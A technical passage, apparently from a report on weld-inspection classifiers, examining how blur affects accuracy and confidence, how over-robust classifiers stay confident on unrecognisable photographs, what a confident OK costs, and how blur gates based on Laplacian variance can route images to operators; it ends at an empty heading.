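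In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic and colleagues directly measured the effect of input resolution under blur. They scaled ImageNet pictures to 384 pixels on the shorter side, blurred them with a disk-shaped kernel, and then resized them to several input sizes for the same trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable.

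| Blur radius at 384 pixels | Radius after resizing to 256 | Accuracy at 256 | Radius after resizing to 512 | Accuracy at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.9% | 0 | 90.8% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 85.4% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 81.5% | 5.3 | 66.9% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 61.0% | 10.7 | 22.5% |

The same network, with the same weights, performs equally well at both sizes on sharp pictures. At the heaviest blur shown, it performs far worse at the larger size. A tester who saw only the two curves might easily attribute the difference to architecture.

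Enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur, which accounts for the gap. When the blur radius is the same in the network's input pixels, accuracy is slightly higher at the larger size. At a radius of 5.3 pixels, it is 66.9% at the larger size and 61.0% at the smaller. At 2.7 pixels, it is 85.4% and 81.5%.

On a production line, however, the blur is in the photograph before it is resized. Shrinking the photograph also shrinks the blur, so a classifier with a small input tends to look more stable. That isn't a good reason to choose one, because it may miss small defects even in a sharp photograph. Reducing a 1920-pixel photograph to 224 pixels, for example, shrinks a pit 6 pixels wide to 0.7 pixels. A fair comparison gives both architectures the same input size, large enough to show the smallest defect that matters.

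### Convolution and attention

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and VGG, slide small filters over the image and combine the results layer by layer. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and use attention, a mechanism that lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. Because attention links distant parts of an image from the first layer, transformers might depend less on local texture.

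Kim and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, transformers often lost less accuracy than convolutional networks on damaged pictures. But those studies mixed blur with other changes, such as brightness, and most either compared whole families of networks or also varied the training. They therefore don't show whether attention itself helps against blur, and the gap between two architectures might be different for blur than for noise.

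Kagiyama and colleagues trained a ResNet and a small transformer of similar size (2.27 and 1.89 million weights) on the same cell pictures. At a blur of σ = 1.6, the ResNet's macro-F1 fell from 0.554 to 0.445, or 80% of its original score. The transformer's fell from 0.917 to 0.598, or 65% of its original score, but was still higher than the ResNet's score on sharp pictures.

Which network is more robust depends on the measure. The ResNet lost less accuracy, but it started with much lower accuracy on sharp pictures, and a classifier that is often wrong on those can have a flat curve. Kagiyama and colleagues concluded that no architecture had a clear advantage in resisting blur, but the transformer is clearly the better choice of classifier at every level of blur they tested.

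Differences between newer models can be too slight to measure with a small test. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models that answer questions about pictures, using 100 pictures with a Gaussian blur of σ = 2. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for SmolVLM2 and by 4 for Qwen-3B, a difference of one picture. The larger Qwen-7B's accuracy did not fall, but a compressed version of it, which stores its weights less precisely, lost 3 points. Compression leaves the architecture unchanged, so it could be another reason two curves differ. A loss of three pictures in 100 is weak evidence that compression does harm, but a factory should still run the sweep on the exact version it will install.

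### Pretraining and image preparation

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection of images before adapting it to a particular task. A network pretrained on millions of images might tolerate blur better because many of those images were probably blurred.

The cell pictures give little evidence that large pretrained networks withstand blur better. UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, kept only 60% of its score at σ = 1.6, less than the small transformer that Kagiyama and colleagues trained from scratch. The comparison isn't clean, though, because they enlarged the pictures from 40 to 224 pixels for UNI and retrained only its last part. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also found that large pretrained models still have trouble with blur. Frosted-glass blur reduced ImageNet accuracy by 9.4% for a model with no extra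 training for the task.

An apparent effect of pretraining can also come from a detail of image preparation. Before an image enters a network, software normally subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. In the noise study, transformers with CLIP pretraining did worse than other transformers, and Kim and colleagues traced much of the difference to these constants. They adapted one CLIP model to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Under noise, it reached 76.3% accuracy with its usual constants and 87.2% with those many other transformers use.

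The explanation is partly mathematical. Suppose the network's output can change by at most L times the change in its prepared input. If the preparation divides by a standard deviation s, a change of size d in the pixels can change the output by at most

L × d/s.

CLIP's smallest s is about 0.26, compared with 0.5 for the other constants, so the ceiling is 1.91 times as high. This argument holds for any change to the pixels, including blur, whereas the mathematical arguments for large filters and average pooling assume random noise. But a higher ceiling doesn't mean that typical changes are larger. For blur, the constants are a possible cause, and a tester can easily check them by retraining the same network with each set.

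### Blur in the training data

The largest and most consistent effects come from training on blurred pictures. Vasiljevic and colleagues showed this for convolutional networks in 2016, when most networks learned only from sharp photographs. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell from 90.88% on sharp pictures to 60.97% at a blur radius of 8. They then continued training the network for three passes through a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. This fine-tuning raised accuracy at radius 8 to 87.01% and lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.29 percentage points.

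Most of the original loss came from the training data, since fine-tuning improved VGG-16 by 26 points with the same architecture, and the blurred pictures evidently still contained enough information. Changing the architecture made much less difference. A ResNet trained on sharp pictures scored 66.14% at radius 8, about 5 points better than the original VGG-16.

More recent studies also find that training on blurred pictures makes classifiers more robust to blur. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on sharp CIFAR-10 pictures was only about 20% accurate at a blur of σ = 2. When 10% to 20% of the training pictures were blurred, accuracy rose above 80%. Each setting was repeated ten times, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* shows that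 transformers benefit too, and that stronger blur in training led to larger gains on blurred pictures.

The mixture matters, as other results from VGG-16 show:

| Fine-tuning data | Sharp | Defocus, radius 8 | Horizontal motion, 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 60.97% | 83.32% |
| Sharp, and defocus of radius 2 to 8 | 90.59% | 87.01% | 80.66% |
| Defocus of radius 8 only | 16.10% | 88.43% | 28.02% |
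| Sharp, and camera shake | 90.56% | 82.36% | 88.52% |

A network trained only on heavily blurred pictures could no longer classify sharp ones. Training on defocus blur slightly reduced accuracy under motion blur, while training on irregular camera shake improved accuracy under both. Vibration causes the blur on the Renault line, so training on box-blurred pictures might improve the box-filter curve without helping much on real photographs.

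Training also changed the network's confidence. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and grows as the probabilities spread out. For the original network, average entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp pictures, equivalent to an even choice among about 3 classes, to 3.80 at radius 8, equivalent to an even choice among about 45. The answers were often wrong, but a system could treat the falling confidence as a warning and ask for another photograph.

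After fine-tuning on the mixture, entropy at radius 8 was only 1.66, equivalent to an even spread over about 5 classes. This confidence is appropriate while the content is still recognisable, but it can make a classifier over-robust if it persists beyond the recognition limit.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for a sharp picture and its blurred copy. After fine-tuning, the values in their example still differed widely in the early layers but were much more alike in the late ones. This suggests that tolerance to blur doesn't have to come from the first-layer filters. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* found a similar link in newer models, where accuracy fell roughly linearly as alterations caused larger changes in a model's final internal description of its pictures. A tester can measure that change without labels to help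 find where in the network two classifiers start to differ.

### Separating architecture from training

A factory choosing between two finished classifiers can simply compare their results. To find out whether the architecture caused the difference, it has to train both designs again under the same conditions:

1. Use the same training, validation and test welds for both, with the same labels.
2. Keep the input size, cropping, resizing method and normalisation constants the same.
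3. Apply the same augmentation, meaning the same random changes to training pictures, including any blur.
4. Either start both from random weights or pretrain both on the same data.
5. Train each design several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the pictures.
6. Run the same sweep on every trained network.

Identical training settings aren't always fair, because transformers and convolutional networks often learn best at different speeds. Kagiyama and colleagues trained their ResNet for up to 50 passes through the data and their transformer for up to 80. A reasonable compromise is to give each design the same number of attempts to find good settings, and to choose the settings by the same score on the same validation pictures.

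Stability curves are also harder to compare when the classifiers differ in accuracy on sharp pictures. The tester can restrict one comparison to welds that both classifiers get right when the photographs are sharp, so that both start from 100%. If the tester selects welds using only one classifier, the other may start lower. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* used pictures that SmolVLM2 had answered correctly, and Qwen-3B started at only 81% on them.

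Training each design both with and without blur shows how the two causes interact. For two designs and five seeds, this takes 20 training runs. The invented results below are the average share of defective welds still classified as KO at k = 11.

| | Trained on sharp images | Trained on sharp and blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 71% | 90% |
| Transformer | 77% | 91% |

The transformer leads by 6 points after training on sharp images but by only 1 point after training with blur. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. The 6-point lead is then probably real, but the 1-point lead could easily be chance. Blur training improves both designs by far more than either lead, so this factory should change the training data before the architecture.

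Real variation between seeds can be much larger. In one of Kim and colleagues' noise experiments, two versions of ResNet-50 averaged 38.1% and 34.0% over five runs, with standard deviations of 11.3 and 10.4 points. The standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points, so the 4.1-point gap isn't evidence that either version is better. A tester who ran each version once could have found a gap of 15 points in either direction.

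## Classifiers that stay confident on unrecognisable images

A classifier is over-robust if it keeps both its answer and its confidence beyond the recognition limit L. For photograph i, with answer a_i(k) and confidence p_i(k), this means that at some kernel size k > L

a_i(k) = a_i(1), a_i(k) ≠ UNKNOWN and p_i(k) ≥ t,

where t is the confidence at which the factory accepts an answer without asking the operator. The share of photographs that meet all three conditions is the over-robustness rate at that kernel size.

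The condition on confidence matters because you can't tell a dangerous classifier from a harmless one by its stability curve. In the invented results below, L = 11 and two classifiers with only OK and KO outputs classify the same 1,000 welds, 14 of them defective. Both classify every sharp photograph correctly, and both output OK for every weld from k = 21 onwards.

| k | Stability of A and B | Mean confidence of A | Mean confidence of B |
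|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 96% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 97% | 91% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 97% | 70% |
| 21 | 98.6% | 98% | 58% |
| 31 | 98.6% | 98% | 54% |

Suppose the factory sends a photograph to the operator whenever the confidence is below 90%. At k = 21, A is over-robust. At least four-fifths of its answers pass without review, because a larger share below 90% would pull its average confidence below 98%. B is mostly not over-robust. At most a fifth of its answers can pass, because with two classes the confidence never falls below 50%.

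The definition leaves out one serious error. A's answer on the 14 defective welds changes from KO to a confident OK, so A isn't over-robust on them, but the welds still leave the factory. A tester should therefore report the share of defective welds that receive a confident OK beyond L, whatever the classifier answered on the sharp photograph.

### How much of the stability is excess

Researchers have defined over-robustness formally for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network by their properties and their links to other nodes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, compare a classifier f with a reference classifier g that stands for the true class. An altered input x′ is an over-robust example if

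f(x) = g(x), g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = f(x).

In other words, f classifies the original input correctly, the alteration changes the true class, and f's answer stays the same. A classifier that gives every input the same class passes any ordinary robustness test, but it fails under this definition whenever its original answer was correct and the alteration changes the true class.

To get a reliable g, Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities and calculated the best possible classifier for them. They then counted how many links they could change before f's answer changed, and what share of those changes came after the true class had changed. For a standard graph network, the share was 30.3% in one setting. It fell to 20.9% when the network also used the known labels of other nodes. A stronger method of choosing which links to change gave 11.4%, so the figure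 depends on how the links are chosen as well as on the network.

For blur, the reference is the human judgement, which becomes UNKNOWN beyond L. If r_i is the largest kernel size up to which photograph i keeps its answer, the equivalent measure is

excess = 1 − Σ (min(r_i, L) − 1) / Σ (r_i − 1).

With L = 11, a classifier that keeps all its answers up to k = 41 has an excess of 1 − 10/40, or 75%. If the sweep had stopped at k = 21, its excess would have been 50%. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing classifiers over the same sweep.

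### Why erasing a defect leads to a confident OK

A weld is KO if it has even one visible defect and OK only if it has no defects. A blur that erases the defects therefore makes the picture resemble the sound welds in the training data.

A simplified model shows what happens to the confidence. Suppose the classifier starts from the share of defective welds in its training data, here 1.4%, and adds the evidence e that it finds in the picture:

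ln(P(KO)/P(OK)) = ln(0.014/0.986) + e = −4.25 + e.

A visible defect makes e positive, and a clearly sound surface makes it negative. As blur erases a pit that began with e = 8, the output changes as follows:

| Evidence e | P(KO) | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.7% | KO | 97.7% |
| 4 | 43.7% | OK | 56.3% |
| 2 | 9.5% | OK | 90.5% |
| 0 | 1.4% | OK | 98.6% |

The classifier's confidence dips and then recovers, although the picture contains less information at each step. A tester who looked only at the first and last rows would see high confidence in both and miss the dip.

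The final 98.6% is the expected result of normal training. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each picture is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. If a picture carries no information and 1.4% of welds are defective, the average loss is lowest when the network gives KO a probability of 1.4% and OK the remaining 98.6%. When defects are rare, the network therefore learns to answer OK with high confidence for such pictures, and a factory that accepts any answer above 90% will accept these too.

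A classifier is at fault when it is even more confident than that. If a sharp, clean surface gives evidence of e = −3, confidence in OK is 99.93%. Blur should remove this evidence too, lowering confidence to 98.6%. A classifier that reacts only to visible defects gives 99.93% in both cases, so its output doesn't distinguish a weld without defects from a photograph that couldn't show any. The difference is almost invisible on a confidence curve but much clearer on a plot of P(KO), which should rise twentyfold, from 0.07% to 1.4%.

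Some developers rebalance the training data, and *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* mentions resampling as a remedy for rare defects. With equal numbers of OK and KO photographs, the classifier's default probability of OK becomes 50%. But a blurred defective weld still looks more like a sound weld than like a defect in sharp focus, so rebalancing alone may not prevent the classifier from confidently labelling it OK.

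Tests with yes/no questions have produced the same collapse. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and marked one object in each with a red box. They asked five small vision-language models whether the object belonged to a given category, once with the right category and once with a wrong one. In the thickest fog, three of the models answered "no" almost every time, so they were right on 99% to 100% of the wrong-category questions and at most 1% of the right-category ones. Their average confidence was between 92% and 100%. Uniform grey pictures had a similar effect.

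Fog removes information differently from blur, but the question has the same structure as the one in weld inspection, since "no" fits any picture in which the thing asked about is not visible. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed the picture altogether. Several models, including LLaVA and Qwen3-8B, then answered "no" to all 300 questions and so missed every case where the correct answer was "yes".

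### Cues that survive the blur

A classifier can also stay confident because it never relied on the weld. The background, the colour of the metal and the position of the seam are large-scale features, so they survive heavy blur. A network that has learned to associate one of them with defects can still use it when the photograph is too blurred for anyone to see a defect.

In the weld project at Faurecia, engineers used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's answer. The network had good overall accuracy, but it passed one defective weld as OK, and the heatmap for that weld highlighted the wrong region.

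Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested the effect by adding false cues to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel near the edge of each training picture identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on these pictures but misread 73.8% of the test pictures, which lacked the pixel. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, while the test pictures paired digits and textures at random. The error rate on the test pictures was 87.8%, although the digits were still legible.

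Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that a network ignores changes that matter for its task. They attribute it partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. Once one pixel predicts the label perfectly, learning the shapes of the digits doesn't reduce the loss further. When they added terms to the loss that discourage excessive invariance, without otherwise changing the network, errors in the pixel test fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. That supports their explanation, though the remaining errors suggest it is incomplete.

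They also built a network that can run backwards, turning its final values into a picture. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one photograph with all the other final values from a second. Running the network backwards on this mixture produced a picture that looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. A classifier's probabilities can therefore stay the same while the visible content changes completely.

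Ordinary photo datasets contain such cues without anyone planting them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) gradually masked the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, starting with those that mattered least to a network's confidence, until only 5% remained. A ResNet20 trained on whole pictures was 92.5% accurate on these remnants, the same as on the full pictures, and its confidence was 3.5 percentage points higher on average. Four people classified such remnants correctly only 19.2% of the time.

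Carter and colleagues stress that the cues are real regularities in the data. They trained a new network only on the remnants, and it was just as accurate on the remnants of new pictures. This result may exaggerate the point, because an existing network chose the pixels and their arrangement could itself reveal the answer. In a control experiment that avoided this problem, a network trained on a random 5% of the pixels was still right about half the time, five times as often as by guessing. On ImageNet, the pixels that sufficed for 90% confidence were often near the border, and a network recognised one traffic light from pixels of sky.

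A deliberate search can find unrecognisable pictures that a classifier labels with near-certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeatedly altered pictures at random and kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds, they had meaningless patterns that a digit classifier identified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.1%, but irregular noise reached only 21.6%. Many of the regular patterns contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

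These figures show that high confidence is no evidence of recognisable content. They don't predict how confident a classifier will be on a blurred weld, because blur isn't optimised to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that networks with more classes may be harder to fool, so a weld classifier with only two or three may be more vulnerable.

### Training that rewards too much stability

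Adding blurred pictures to the training data makes classifiers more stable, but it can also make them over-robust. The usual software blurs a photograph and keeps its original label, so a defective weld is still labelled 100% KO even when the blur has removed every trace of the defect.

Cross-entropy loss falls as confidence in a correct answer rises, even when the picture is unrecognisable. The loss is 0.51 at 60% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. If sound and defective welds look alike when blurred, the network's errors on the defective ones should keep its confidence near the proportion of sound welds in the training set. But a large network can memorise the backgrounds of a few hundred defective welds and learn to report defects from those. It then makes no errors on the training pictures, so its confidence can approach 100%.

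Requiring a classifier's answers to stay stable over too wide a range of image changes causes a similar problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by altering pictures of handwritten digits just enough to change the digit that people read. For example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Forty people labelled the altered pictures. An automatic method that changed as few pixels as possible succeeded on 55 of 100 pictures. On those 55, an ordinary network agreed with the people's new label 80% of the time, but a network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38%.

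Another network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test pictures, its answer would still match the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 pictures within that limit and had people label them. The network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with people in 12% of cases. The proof was correct, but it also applied to pictures that had changed enough to need a different label.

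The equivalent mistake for blur is to require stability up to the same kernel size for every weld. Under the assumptions of the earlier pit calculation, a pit 12 pixels wide stays visible up to about k = 29, and a pit 3 pixels wide only up to about k = 7. A factory could reasonably require KO answers to stay the same up to k = 21 for the large pit, but a classifier could meet that requirement for the small pit only by using something other than the pit.

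Comparing a classifier with people doesn't always reveal its mistakes on blurred images. Tramèr and colleagues count only altered pictures that people can still label, and put the rest in a "garbage class". A heavily blurred photograph of a defective weld may belong in that class, but it may also look like a clean seam, so that people and the classifier both wrongly call the weld OK. Beyond L, the desired answer is UNKNOWN even if everyone would call the weld OK from the photograph.

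### Confidence in degraded photographs

Researchers can measure a vision-language model's confidence by asking it for a number or by using the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) used the first method to test GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with defocus blur, noise and compression at five severities. The models were overconfident in most of the experiments, and on difficult questions the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the damage increased. Under heavy blur, Claude mistook a bridge in Kyoto for a view of Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence for that photograph was at least 60% at every severity. These models are now old, and the two main tests had only 36 and 29 questions.

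Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured the stated and internal confidence of two small models on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL was still 93% accurate under the strongest motion blur, a horizontal box filter, so its high confidence was mostly justified. Severe darkness reduced its accuracy from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but its stated confidence was still 87% and its internal confidence fell by less than 6 percentage points.

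Ferdous also used a score called AUROC to check whether confidence could pick out the errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2-VL's internal confidence, it was 0.96 under the strongest motion blur but only 0.62 in severe darkness, which 100 photographs are too few to distinguish from chance. A confidence threshold a factory tuned on mildly degraded pictures may therefore fail when the content disappears.

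Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern in fog when they offered four possible answers instead of yes and no. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% on clear photographs to 25%, the level of chance, in the thickest fog, but its average internal confidence was still 81%. Its confidence was 82% on a uniform grey picture, so its confidence in thick fog evidently didn't depend on the scene. SmolVLM2's confidence, however, fell to 38% as its accuracy dropped, though it had been too low in light fog.

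A model's confidence can become less useful even when its accuracy holds fairly steady. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that under some kinds of image damage, Gemma4-E4B's accuracy changed only moderately while its AUROC fell much more. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence stayed at about 99.9% throughout one set of questions, so no threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

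Missing visual information also seems harder for models to detect than other problems. In one part of the benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), models scored 26.2% for declining questions whose visual information was missing and 78.5% for declining questions that were unanswerable because of their meaning.

### What a confident OK costs

The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a cost to every combination of true state and answer:

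| True state | Called KO | Called OK | Called UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| KO | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| OK | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

If a photograph carries no information, the chance p that the weld is defective is simply the defect rate. At the 1.4% rate in the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's dataset, the average costs are:

- OK: 0.014 × 3,000 + 0.986 × 0.4 = 42.4
- KO: 0.014 × 26.4 + 0.986 × 30 = 29.9
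- UNKNOWN: 0.014 × 41 + 0.986 × 20 = 20.3

So OK costs about twice as much as UNKNOWN on average, even though it is correct 98.6% of the time. Nearly all of its cost comes from the 14 defective welds in every thousand. A short trial of 100 unrecognisable photographs has a 24% chance of including no defective welds. In that case, calling them all OK costs 40 and calling them all UNKNOWN costs 2,000, so the over-robust classifier looks 50 times cheaper.

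OK becomes cheaper than UNKNOWN when p is below about 0.66%, as the earlier calculation found. KO becomes cheaper than UNKNOWN only when p is above 10/24.6, or about 41%. Between those values, a photograph should go to the operator as UNKNOWN. The result for a photograph without information therefore depends on how rare the defect is:

| Defect rate | Cost of OK | Cost of KO | Cost of UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
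| 2.2% | 66.4 | 29.9 | 20.5 |
| 1.4% | 42.4 | 29.9 | 20.3 |
| 0.5% | 15.4 | 30.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Under the cost matrix, passing welds that nobody can see has the lower expected cost even when 0.5% of them are defective. By the same reasoning, a factory would save money by passing every weld of that type without photographing it, rather than sending them all to the operator. This conflicts with the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's rule that a defective weld must never pass as OK. A factory that takes the rule seriously has to assign a much higher cost to a false OK. At a defect rate of 0.1%, that cost would have to exceed about 19,600 for UNKNOWN to have a lower expected cost than OK.

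A seam's importance can also change the threshold. The protocol gives the three contest seams weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If a weight multiplies all the costs for a seam, the threshold stays at 0.66%. But the Foundation describes a seam's importance as affecting the cost of a missed defect. Doubling only that cost, from 3,000 to 6,000, would lower the threshold to 0.33%.

The defect rate among welds in blurred photographs may also differ from the average. If the same vibration shakes the camera and disturbs the welding, defective welds will be more common in blurred photographs than in sharp ones. A factory can check this by inspecting the parts shown in a sample of its most blurred photographs.

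### When coarse evidence is still valid

Some confident answers beyond L are justified. L is the blur level at which the smallest important defect disappears, but a missing weld or a large hole can remain visible well beyond L, so a confident KO may be correct and useful. A confident OK is harder to justify because it requires ruling out the small defects too.

Even so, a heavily blurred picture could contain indirect evidence about small defects. If overheating causes pits and also discolours a wide band of metal, for example, the discolouration would survive a blur that erased the pits. A classifier that used it would be relying on a real connection. The regularities that Carter and colleagues found were also real, in the sense that they held for new pictures from the same collection. But a cue that holds within one collection may fail after a change of lamp or steel supplier.

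A score that stays flat under blur doesn't show whether a classifier is using such evidence. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), defocus blur reduced Phi-3-Vision's score on questions about figures from 57.6 to 26.8, but its score on geometry problems went from 41.8 to 42.3. The geometry diagrams may have stayed legible, or the model may have answered from the text alone. Four controls can distinguish these possibilities for welds.

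The tester first needs equal numbers of defective and sound welds, blurred beyond L. If P(KO) tends to be higher for the defective welds, something in the pictures still distinguishes the two groups. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random defective weld has a higher P(KO) than a random sound one. It can reveal a difference even when the classifier calls every weld OK. With 100 welds in each group, an AUROC below about 0.58 could be due to chance.

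The tester can then hide the weld to find out where the classifier gets its evidence. The Foundation's dataset gives the coordinates of a box around the weld for 90% of its images. The tester can fill this box with the average colour of the surrounding metal, blur the picture and run the classifier again. If AUROC doesn't change, the classifier is using evidence from outside the weld. Any filled patch differs from what the classifier was trained on, so the tester should also cover a patch of background of the same size and compare the results.

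A uniform grey image shows the classifier's default output. If P(KO) is the same for this image as for heavily blurred welds, the blurred photographs add no information. Plain grey is unlike any photograph from the factory, so it also helps to test the average of many photographs of the same seam, which has the usual colours and layout but shows no particular weld.

To shuffle the backgrounds, the tester cuts out each weld and pastes it into a randomly chosen photograph of the same seam, so that the background no longer indicates the weld's state. The tester also pastes some welds back into their own photographs to check whether the cut edges affect the answer. Jacobsen and colleagues paired digits and textures at random in the same way, which revealed a flaw in a network that had seemed perfect.

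The pattern of results identifies the source of the confidence:

| Result beyond L | Coarse evidence in the weld | Cue in the background | Default only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole picture | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUROC, weld hidden | about 0.5 | above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUROC, backgrounds shuffled | above 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| P(KO) compared with grey image | varies between welds | varies between welds | about the same |

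Real evidence in the weld may still be too weak to justify an OK. It has to lower the chance of a defect from the base rate of 1.4% to below 0.66%, so the weld's appearance must be at least 2.1 times as common among sound welds as among defective ones. Suppose 90% of sound welds have no discolouration. If 50% of defective welds have none either, the ratio is 1.8, and a blurred weld without discolouration should still go to the operator. If 40% of defective welds have none, the ratio is 2.25, and OK is narrowly the better answer under the contest's costs.

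## Making a classifier decline images it cannot judge

The easiest way to handle an over-robust classifier is to add a separate program that rejects blurred photographs before classification or low-confidence answers after it. Retraining the classifier takes longer and needs suitable examples, but it can teach the classifier itself to answer UNKNOWN.

### A blur gate before the classifier

A blur gate measures the blur in each photograph and sends the photograph to the operator if the blur is too strong. The usual measure is the variance of the Laplacian, which *Solar image quality assessment* (2024) describes as a fast and reliable way to focus microscopes automatically. For each pixel, the gate adds the values of the four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value:

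x[i + 1, j] + x[i − 1, j] + x[i, j + 1] + x[i, j − 1] − 4x[i, j].

*Image-based Detection of Segment Misalignment in Multi-mirror Satellites using Transfer Learning* (2024) measures blur using second differences of the brightness f. Along a row, f(x + 1) − 2f(x) + f(x − 1) is zero where the brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large at an abrupt edge. The Laplacian adds the same quantity along the column. The gate takes the variance of the Laplacian over the whole image, and a low variance suggests blur.

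The earlier edge between 30 and 180 gives these results. All rows are the same, so only the horizontal differences count.

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | 150 | −150 | 0 | 0 | 7,500 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 833 |
| k = 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 300 |

The score falls quickly with blur, but it also depends on contrast. A perfectly sharp edge between 30 and 60 also scores 300, so a gate with a threshold of 500 would reject it along with the blurred one. The gate can therefore reject a sharp image of a smooth, evenly lit seam and accept a blurred image of a rough one.

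Random noise with a standard deviation of σ adds 20σ² to the sharpness score, because the squares of the Laplacian's weights add up to 20. Noise of 5 grey levels therefore adds 500 points, even to a photograph that is completely out of focus. Simulating blur with a box filter removes most of that noise, so a threshold set on simulated blur may let real blurred photographs through.

The variance also depends on resolution, and the Renault photographs come in two resolutions. If software halves the width of the k = 5 row by averaging pairs of pixels, the ramp becomes steeper and the variance rises fivefold. *Spatially-Varying Blur Detection Based on Multiscale Fused and Sorted Transform Coefficients* (2017) warns against judging blur at a single resolution for a similar reason.

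Published thresholds vary accordingly. *Impact of Automatic Image Classification and Blind Deconvolution in Improving Text Detection* (2022) got its best results on photographs of text with a threshold of 100, while *Detecting Blurred Ground-based Sky/Cloud Images* (2021) uses 12 for pictures of the sky. In the Renault metadata, a "clean" photograph scores above 950, though that score doesn't define the domain. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation computed the score with OpenCV but doesn't name the measure.

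One option is to vary the threshold with the surrounding images. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) compares each frame's score with the average score of the frames around it. This suits drone video, where losing a few frames does little harm. On a production line, it would reject many sharp photographs, and if vibration blurred every photograph in a shift, it would still accept the less blurred ones. It makes more sense there to set a separate threshold for each seam and resolution, and to measure blur only inside the box around the weld.

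Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, built a rule-based gate for Renault's weld classifier. LNE, a French testing and certification body, tested it on 11,000 images and expected it to catch medium or strong disturbances. The gate caught 90% of the images with vertical motion blur and 96% of those with horizontal blur. Its precision was 68% for both, so about a third of its alarms were false. The work this creates for operators depends on the mix of images. If half of the test images had been blurred, the gate would also have rejected 42% to 45% of the usable ones.

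Kaakai and Raffi set the permitted range of blur from the classifier's own F1 score, which drops sharply outside that range. An over-robust classifier that relied on background cues could keep a high score well beyond the human recognition limit, and the gate would then accept images it should decline. Setting the range from the human limit avoids this problem.

Kaakai and Raffi recommend that a monitor not fail for the same reasons as the model it monitors. A simple gate has this one advantage over the other remedies, because it does not use the network and so meets that condition fairly well.

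### A confidence threshold

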